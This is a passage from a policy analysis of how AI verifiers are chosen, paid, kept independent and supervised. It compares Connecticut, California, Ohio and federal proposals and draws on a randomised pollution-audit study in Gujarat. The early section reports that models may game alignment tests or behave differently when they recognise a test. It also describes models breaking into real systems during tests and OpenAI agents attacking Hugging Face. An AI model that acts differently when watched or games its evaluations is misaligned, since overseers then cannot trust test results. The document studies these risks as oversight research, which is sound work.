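A missed referral is easy to recognise, but testers have far less to go on when the risk is that a model will deliberately work against the people in charge of it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies don't make standardised claims about it that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Developers report scores on tests of a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what they intend, but Cotra points out that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

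A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If the chatbot could tell the 300 conversations apart from real ones, the result would apply only to conversations like those 300.

Evaluators can also miss incidents when a search, even a large one, leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a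 fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest existing examples of a verifier's work, because the company argues that a risk is low and outsiders judge whether the evidence supports that claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but warned that the company's evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning. METR (2026) found in May that a later report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

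The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and their best guess was that it was correct. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

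Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief, and they had only the internal version of the report.

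An evaluator can therefore believe that a risk is low and still doubt the tests that are supposed to show it. The reason for the belief also affects how long the belief stays valid. If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, a more capable successor needs a new assessment even if the company keeps every safeguard.

More access doesn't necessarily settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold in a verifier's application could be just as hard to apply.

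A Connecticut verification would record that a model met its targets, but companies and customers may take it to mean that the model is safe. The commissioner could require verifiers' annual reports to state, for each risk, how large a problem their tests might have missed.

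## What makes a verifier independent

Section 47 requires a Connecticut verifier to be an "independent third-party entity" but doesn't define the phrase. In practice, a verifier is independent if the company it examines can't influence its findings. A company could influence them by owning or managing the verifier, paying it, choosing it, restricting what it sees, or controlling what it publishes. A verifier protected from one of these pressures may still be exposed to others.

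A verifier that is independent on paper can still depend on one customer for most of its income. Suppose a verifier earns $3 million a year, $2 million of it from one chatbot developer. The developer owns no part of the verifier, has no say in its management, and pays the same fee whether its chatbots pass or fail. But if the verifier fails the chatbots and the developer takes its business elsewhere, the verifier will have to dismiss most of its staff. The staff know this, so they have a reason to pass the chatbots even if the developer never threatens them.

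### Ownership and personal ties

Ownership is the easiest part of independence to write a rule for, since a regulator can ask for a list of shareholders. A rule about possible future owners is harder to write. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of four outside assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A ban on shareholdings would not cover such an approach, even though an assessor that hopes for a second offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it wants to remain a separate company. Still, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

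Personal ties pose an even harder problem for independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules.

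METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence against this, even though they usually agreed that the risk was low. Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked in or near the companies that build them, so a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a laboratory might leave nobody competent. A milder rule would require verifiers to disclose such ties and keep the people concerned off the relevant assessments.

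### Who pays

California's law, as reproduced by GovBuddy, lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the IVO may not accept terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the result. The Government Operations Agency, which will write the detailed criteria, must also consider whether an IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on that company.

The verifier with one dominant client could meet both conditions. Its fee for this year's work doesn't depend on the result, but next year's contract might. The law also tells the agency to consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement, so the agency could close this gap, for example by limiting the share of income that an IVO earns from any one client. Connecticut's commissioner has less guidance but could start by asking each applicant how much of its income comes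 from its largest client.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) contains a stricter test than either state's law. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The invented verifier would fail that test.

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, when it announced the arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. A consultancy with many other clients can probably survive the loss of one evaluation contract, but its independence would be weaker if it also hoped to sell the same client other services.

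Accepting free resources from a developer can also compromise a verifier's independence. In 2026 METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free of charge, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so a weakness common to that family could have affected the inquiry.

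The $400,000 in credits probably didn't give OpenAI much influence over METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The credits were worth less than 1% of that. But a new verifier with a budget of $1 million might be unable to investigate at all unless the company under investigation supplied the computing power.

Evidence from finance suggests that the amount a verifier has at stake affects its independence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

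### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran their own test of the problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

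The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed members with degrees in chemistry, biology and engineering, and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that disclosed their audit fees reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

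The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones, choosing at random. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
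3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors weren't expecting it. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41% within it. Auditors had reported levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of the factories, but the colleges found levels in that range at only 19%. Many auditors had evidently made up readings that would pass without looking odd.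 Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the re-measurements.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-measurements. Some firms audited factories both with and without the new rules, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

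About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

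These results are consistent because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. When the board found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it responded over 70% of the time by threatening to close the factory or by cutting off its utilities. Factories less than 50% over the limit faced such measures in under 10% of cases. Accurate reports therefore changed factories' behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

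The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't assign it at random. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and re-checks would be less effective if factories could still hire auditors known to be lenient.

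### Would the same rules work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in all third-party audit markets have poor incentives to tell the truth, but warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat's auditors misreported despite certification, limits on repeat business and the threat of removal. This is a concern for Connecticut, where Section 47 includes approval and the threat of removal but leaves conflict-of-interest policies to each applicant.

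Random assignment would be the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment for Connecticut to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, but Connecticut will approve at most five verifiers, and they may cover different risks. If only one of them tests chatbots for dangerous medical advice, a company with a medical chatbot would get that verifier with or without a random draw. A company that draws a strict verifier can also leave the pilot, while a Gujarat factory risked closure if it refused an audit.

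Penalties also differ. If the only consequence of an honest report on a chatbot is that the company goes without a certificate, the company may not fix anything, though it might if customers or courts care about verification.

The fixed fee would be difficult to set. In Gujarat, one flat rate could cover the average audit because the factories were similar and the measurements were routine. The credits alone for METR's inquiry cost more than 400 times as much as one of those audits, while a verifier could test a simple chatbot for far less. Evaluators of advanced models also need time to learn a company's systems, so assignments of longer than a year may be preferable, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for auditors who have to learn a client's books.

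Re-measurement is the part that best suits AI. Pollution varies between visits, but a company can preserve the version of a chatbot that the verifier tested. A second team could repeat the same 300 conversations with it and compare the results. Some answers would vary by chance, but large differences would reveal careless or invented results. If the original conversations were too easy, repeating them would produce the same misleading score, so the second team should also write new ones.

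The team that rechecks a verifier's work shouldn't be another verifier, because it would have a reason to find fault with a competitor. The engineering colleges that re-measured pollution in Gujarat weren't allowed to audit the factories in the experiment, so they had no such reason. Connecticut could use a university laboratory that doesn't sell verifications.

### A clearinghouse between companies and auditors

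The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI companies should not choose or directly pay their auditors. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them itself, and decide which firm carried out each audit. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system.

The plan resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat reform. An auditor that gave an unfavourable report would still get its next assignment from the clearinghouse, so even one with a dominant client would no longer need to please that client. A national body could also draw on more auditors than Connecticut's five, which would make neutral assignment more meaningful.

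The opt-in fee is a weak point. Auditors wouldn't depend on any single company, but the system would depend on the companies as a group, and they could stop paying if they found it too strict. A compulsory fee would solve that problem but be harder to pass. The experience in Gujarat also suggests that the clearinghouse should pay for re-checks, because an auditor guaranteed an assignment and a fee could still do a poor job.

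Companies and donors could create a pooled fund for independent assessments without waiting for Congress. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that an independent nonprofit run such a fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, initially ran an earlier pool, the AI Safety Fund, this way. The new fund would have to define who counts as an independent assessor, for instance by requiring experience in red-teaming and good internal security.

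### The case for letting clients pay

Those who favour client payment can reply that it is normal and works tolerably well elsewhere. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, and manufacturers pay the laboratories that certify their products. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. On this view, a state should not change who pays, but should deter dishonesty through legal liability for bad work and regular re-checks.

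Some simple arithmetic shows when that would work. Return to the verifier with an income of $3 million, and suppose that it will lose its $2 million client if it reports honestly that the client's chatbot failed. If it passes the chatbot instead and someone catches it, it loses its approval and its whole income. Let *q* be the chance of being caught, *C* the client's fees, *T* the verifier's total income, and *L* any damages it must pay. Over one year, a false pass costs more than an honest failure when

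*q* × (*T* + *L*) > *C*.

Without liability, a false pass loses the verifier money on average only if the chance of detection, *q*, exceeds the client's share of the verifier's income. If the client provides two-thirds of that income, *q* must exceed 2/3, so re-checking one case in five, as in Gujarat, would be far too little. If the client provides only 10%, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

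Liability lowers the chance of detection needed to deter a false pass. If the verifier with the dominant client also had to pay $7 million in damages when caught, a false pass would stop being profitable once the chance of detection rose above 20%. This calculation leaves out professional pride and future years' income. It also assumes that the verifier could pay the damages, but a small verifier without insurance might go bankrupt long before it paid $7 million.

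Reputation also helps. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also think a market with only a few large auditors gives each of them more reason to protect its reputation, which is mildly encouraging for a pilot as small as Connecticut's. But they add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets don't keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. When Congress reformed the auditing of public companies in 2002, it let companies keep paying their own auditors but created a body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines.

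The reply therefore supports letting clients pay verifiers only if there are also strong checks. Section 47 doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of a verifier's tests. Unless the department arranges such repeat tests itself, it may learn about a false pass only after someone has been hurt.

### Access and publication inside the laboratories

An assessor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for information. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside assessors work inside their offices, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation.

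*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, explains why assessors want this. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a model may do harm before then, while the company is using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

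Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

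OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the work and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners.

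Two of those partners have published detailed terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
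| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Company's control over publication | May require redactions; no veto | May request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | May request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
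| What the assessor may disclose | Whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | The conditions and limits of its work, and how redactions affected its conclusions |

Unlike a verifier with one dominant client, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. A company needs some powers like these to keep people with poor security from handling unreleased models, but it could also use them to keep out an investigator it finds inconvenient. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report publicly on refused requests, which at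 least makes refusals embarrassing for OpenAI.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will test at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released ones. If the most worrying behaviour appears in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the finding will go to the safety committee but not to the public.

Mowshowitz quotes a different restriction on Apollo Research, which can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against the publication of careless remarks and gossip, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal. Apollo may still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

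METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a right to redact can matter. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good safety reason, but a company would also say this to protect its trade secrets. Readers can't tell which consideration mattered more without seeing the missing evidence.

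METR could at least tell readers how far its conclusions rested on redacted material, but readers still have to trust its judgement. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't work out how much evidence should be enough.

California's law handles redaction differently in the annual reports that IVOs must send to the state. The IVO redacts them itself, and only for specified reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. As far as those reasons permit, it must describe and justify what it removed, and it must keep the full information for five years. The law doesn't extend these rules to an IVO's report on a particular model, so a developer could still negotiate terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's for that report.

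All the embedded assessors work with the AI company's permission. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, an AI company can end or decline to renew a voluntary arrangement after an unwelcome report.

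A verifier would be more independent if the state chose it and guaranteed its access, because the laboratory could no longer remove it for finding something unwelcome. An executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, aims to place independent verifiers inside the laboratories that build the most advanced models, and on 23 September 2026 his office announced four experts who will advise on the order. However, the IVO law that Newsom had approved two weeks earlier doesn't require any company to engage a verifier, so the state would need either another source of legal authority or the laboratories' consent.

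## How verifiers are approved and lose approval

A government controls a verifier mainly by deciding whether to approve it and whether to withdraw that approval. In Section 47, the Connecticut General Assembly lists five grounds on which the commissioner may remove a verifier but gives no criteria for choosing one.

### What each kind of approval tells the public

To register, an applicant completes a form and is added to a list, and nobody tests whether it can do the work. California will register AI auditors this way under Assembly Bill 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The public registry will show who each auditor is, what services it claims to offer and where to complain about it. The state must also post a notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement.

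Accreditation goes further, because a specialist body examines the applicant's competence. Its assessors typically watch a laboratory at work, check its methods, and send it samples whose contents they know. The public learns that the laboratory could do a particular test properly at its last assessment. None of the American schemes for AI verifiers requires accreditation, though California asks auditors to list any they hold.

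Designation is a title that a government gives to those who meet its criteria, though others may do the same work without it. California's IVOs will be designated in this way. The title means that officials found the holder qualified, so it is only as useful to the public as the criteria they applied.

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would regulate the most advanced AI models, nobody could act as an IVO without a federal licence. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* also uses the word "licence", but a firm without one could still test chatbots in Ohio, although its findings wouldn't give the client any legal protection. Connecticut's "approval" works much like Ohio's licence.

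Customers may not know how much the government checked. Connecticut bars registered interior designers from presenting their registration as the commissioner's endorsement of their competence, and Public Act 26-100 restates that rule. Section 47 has no similar rule for AI verifiers. A company could advertise that a state-approved organisation had verified its chatbot, and many customers would conclude that the state itself had examined the chatbot.

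### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who decides | Test for approval | Term | Fee for verifiers | Regular supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut approval (enacted) | Department of Consumer Protection | None stated | None stated; the pilot ends in March 2031 | None stated | Data and an annual report |
| California IVO designation (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by January 2028 | None stated | None stated | Annual report on methods, funding and governance |
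| California auditor registry (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | Required information and a fee | Annual fee | Up to the cost of running the scheme | Investigation of complaints |
| Ohio licence (proposed) | Attorney general or an advisory council | Independence and an adequate plan | Annual renewal fee | Enough to cover the state's costs | Annual report, plus audits of verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act licence (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Independence and an adequate plan | None in the licensing provisions | None in the licensing provisions | Reports on each developer at least every six months |

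If a verifier's approval lasts indefinitely, officials must notice when its work gets worse and build a case for removing it. Annual expiry allows them to require the verifier to show that it still deserves approval. Ohio's bill sets a renewal fee but does not say what a verifier must prove to renew, so it gets only part of this advantage.

### Connecticut's missing rule for choosing

Suppose eight competent organisations apply in Connecticut. Three want to test how chatbots respond to users in crisis, three want to test medical advice, and two want to test for leaks of personal data. The department may approve at most five, and section 47 sets no rule for choosing among them.

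The department could approve the first five applicants, which would reward whoever finished the paperwork soonest. It could score the applications and approve the best five, but that might leave nobody checking for data leaks. It could also make sure that every risk has at least one verifier, but it might then have to reject a strong applicant in favour of a weaker one. Each rule is defensible, but they would produce quite different pilots, so the department should publish its rule before it accepts applications. Otherwise a rejected applicant could reasonably suspect that officials had picked the rule to suit the applicants they favoured.

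Because approvals have no term of their own, a place in a full programme opens only when a verifier leaves or the commissioner removes one. If the department approves applicants as they arrive, five mediocre verifiers could fill the programme and shut out an excellent later applicant until 2031. A single application window would avoid this.

Section 47 doesn't require the department to test applicants, who describe their methods and their staff's qualifications. Would-be estate agents in Connecticut, by contrast, must pass a written examination, and the commissioner sets the passing score by regulation. No standard examination for AI verifiers exists, but the commissioner may ask for any additional information needed for the pilot. That could include a practical exercise, such as testing a chatbot with faults already known to the department.

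Applying appears to be free, whereas a professional engineer pays $80 to apply for a licence. Free applications make it easier for small nonprofits to take part, but the department must then review every weak application at its own expense, probably with the one project manager in its budget estimate.

### California's designation and registry

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. SB 813 deals with the IVO title and AB 1405 with the registry.

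The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for removal. The law, as reproduced by GovBuddy, sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. The agency must consider an applicant's independence, whether it employs people with enough technical expertise, and whether it can assess risks and explain the metrics behind its assessments.

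The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know where tests tend to fail, but they work for the IVOs' future clients, and even competing companies may share an interest in lenient criteria. The agency can limit their influence by making the final decisions itself and explaining them.

An earlier version of the bill gave the task to a seven-member commission. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objects that no seven people could have enough expertise in fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The working groups partly address that objection because the agency can bring in different specialists for different subjects.

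In deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, the agency must consider:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Harm caused by a model that the IVO assessed isn't on the list. This fits California's decision to recognise the auditor's skill without giving any status to the model. The annual report also focuses on the auditor. An IVO must summarise its methods and disclose changes in its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to report how many models it assessed or what it found. The agency could therefore receive complete reports for years without learning whether an IVO's assessments were any good.

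The registry under AB 1405 opens by January 2029. From then on, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register. The term covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must provide contact details, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard procedure that names the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy.

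Registered auditors must also follow rules on independence and competence, keep their records for ten years, and tell clients about the limits of each audit. But the agency doesn't verify any of this before it issues a registration number. It may investigate after somebody reports a violation, and it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest the problem before removing it from the registry. A complaint system like this works best for misconduct that someone outside the audit can see, because a client that received an undeservedly good report has little reason to complain.

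The law treats accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting the registry's rules on independence and audit reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates accountants' violations. The board had warned about overlapping oversight in 2025, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Sending these cases to the board may reduce the overlap, but an accountant and another auditor who make the same mistake could now face different investigators.

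It is unclear how the two laws fit together. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. An IVO is a kind of AI auditor but need not audit legal compliance, so a laboratory that only attacks models to find dangerous abilities may or may not qualify as an IVO. The agency will have to settle this in its criteria, because such laboratories have some of the most relevant expertise.

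Opponents argued in 2025 that the registry was premature, since there were no comprehensive standards and few qualified auditors. The Assembly committee drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar complaints, as it thought legislators had failed to require audits mainly because nobody had established who could conduct them and by what standards. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in MLex (2026), calls the new laws a first step towards future audit requirements. A registry can help by showing how many auditors exist and what they claim to do, but it can't supply the missing standards. The law requires auditors to follow industry standards only where appropriate ones are available.

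Even a registry without tests can be expensive. The Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year for staff, software and handling complaints. The low end is about 35 times the yearly cost of Connecticut's project manager. California may charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of the scheme. If 50 auditors had to cover $5 million a year, each would owe $100,000. Many small auditors could not afford that, so the state may have to subsidise the registry.

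### Ohio's licence for each risk

Ohio's attorney general could license an applicant after finding that it has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it verifies will reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Read literally, the second requirement is impossible to meet, because testing can't rule out failure, so officials would have to settle for good evidence. But the wording does require them to judge the plan, which section 47 never expressly does.

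The Ohio General Assembly's bill ties each licence to named risks and, where relevant, to a market segment. If an applicant had a good plan for testing crisis referrals and a poor one for detecting data leaks, the attorney general would license it only for testing crisis referrals. Connecticut's law mentions a verification's "state-approved scope", so its department may be able to do the same, but section 47 doesn't explicitly let it approve part of an application.

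Ohio's bill also contains the amendment procedure that Connecticut lacks. A verifier could change its tests as soon as it sent the attorney general a written notice explaining why. The attorney general would then have six months to reject the change. If it was rejected, the verifier would have 30 days to revise its plan and decide which models to reassess. Testers could therefore respond quickly to a new kind of failure, but a bad change could stay in use for half a year, so an official reading the notice should look first for loosened targets.

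The attorney general could delegate licensing to an AI safety advisory council. Its members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them, except through funds, and could not take a job with an AI company or a verifier for a year after leaving the council. At least one member would represent civil society. Section 47, by contrast, leaves the independence of the people who approve verifiers to Connecticut's general ethics laws.

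As written, supervision would be fairly thorough. In an annual report, each verifier would list every model it had verified, summarise the results, and state whether companies had made the fixes it prescribed. Connecticut's commissioner could ask for the same information, since section 47 lets the commissioner decide the form of the annual report.

Licence fees would pay for this supervision, including audits of the verifiers. Taxpayers would not have to fund it, but the supervisor would face a version of the dominant-client problem. If five licensees paid equal fees and the attorney general removed one, the scheme would lose a fifth of its income until the others paid more.

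The bill belongs to Ohio's 2025–2026 session and will lapse when the session ends unless legislators pass it first.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan are among its backers. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says it is before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Neither committee is known to have voted on it.

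The bill deals with "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that an advanced model materially contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A developer would have to hire a licensed verifier only if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have fewer duties. They would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework, but the auditor would not need a licence.

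King points out that, under these thresholds, a developer with no revenue would not have to hire a verifier, even if it had spent well over $10 billion. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. King would let them lower it too, in case developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

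To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan describing its metrics, methods, corrective action procedure, staff qualifications and any subcontractors. It would also have to explain how its methods would keep up with changes in AI. The two findings required for a licence are almost the same as Ohio's. The applicant must be independent of the AI industry, and its plan must be adequate to ensure that the risk is acceptable. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an acceptable risk as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh.

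Supervision would be closer than in any of the state schemes. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. Officials could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which would help deter false passes.

All of these tasks would fall to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that doesn't yet exist. One criticism of the bill is that it barely provides for this office. A single line in the definitions creates the post and has the Secretary of Commerce fill it, whereas the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The bill authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts. The Under Secretary could charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

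The office would have 180 days from enactment to write rules on safety frameworks, on licensing verifiers, and on which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. It would then have to judge applications, review safety incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. The main requirement is that developers hire a verifier, and they would have up to a year to do so after the office licensed the first one able to take on a client. A slow start would therefore delay this requirement, and it would never take effect if the office licensed no verifiers.

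King's case for the bill contains an indirect answer to this criticism. King thinks the Department of Commerce should set the criteria and step in only when a risk is imminent, while private verifiers supply the expertise. They could recruit engineers who have left AI companies, or people from the insurance industry. The government's own measurement work would stay with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office with no power to regulate. King wants Congress to fund it heavily, and notes that the earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year. That money could come through another bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science committee approved a measure by Obernolte in June to put the centre into law.

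This answers the part of the criticism about technical methods, since the new office could borrow them from CAISI. Someone in the office would still have to decide whether each plan is good enough. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, but the office would have to find the experts and organise their work.

King's argument about competition also depends on a capable office. King expects verifiers to do excellent work because developers will avoid any that are slow, incompetent or expensive. That pressure gives verifiers a reason to be fast and cheap, but not to be strict. The fear of losing a licence would have to keep them strict, and an office without enough staff can't credibly threaten that.

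### Connecticut's five grounds for removal

Section 47 lets the commissioner suspend or revoke an approval on any of these grounds:

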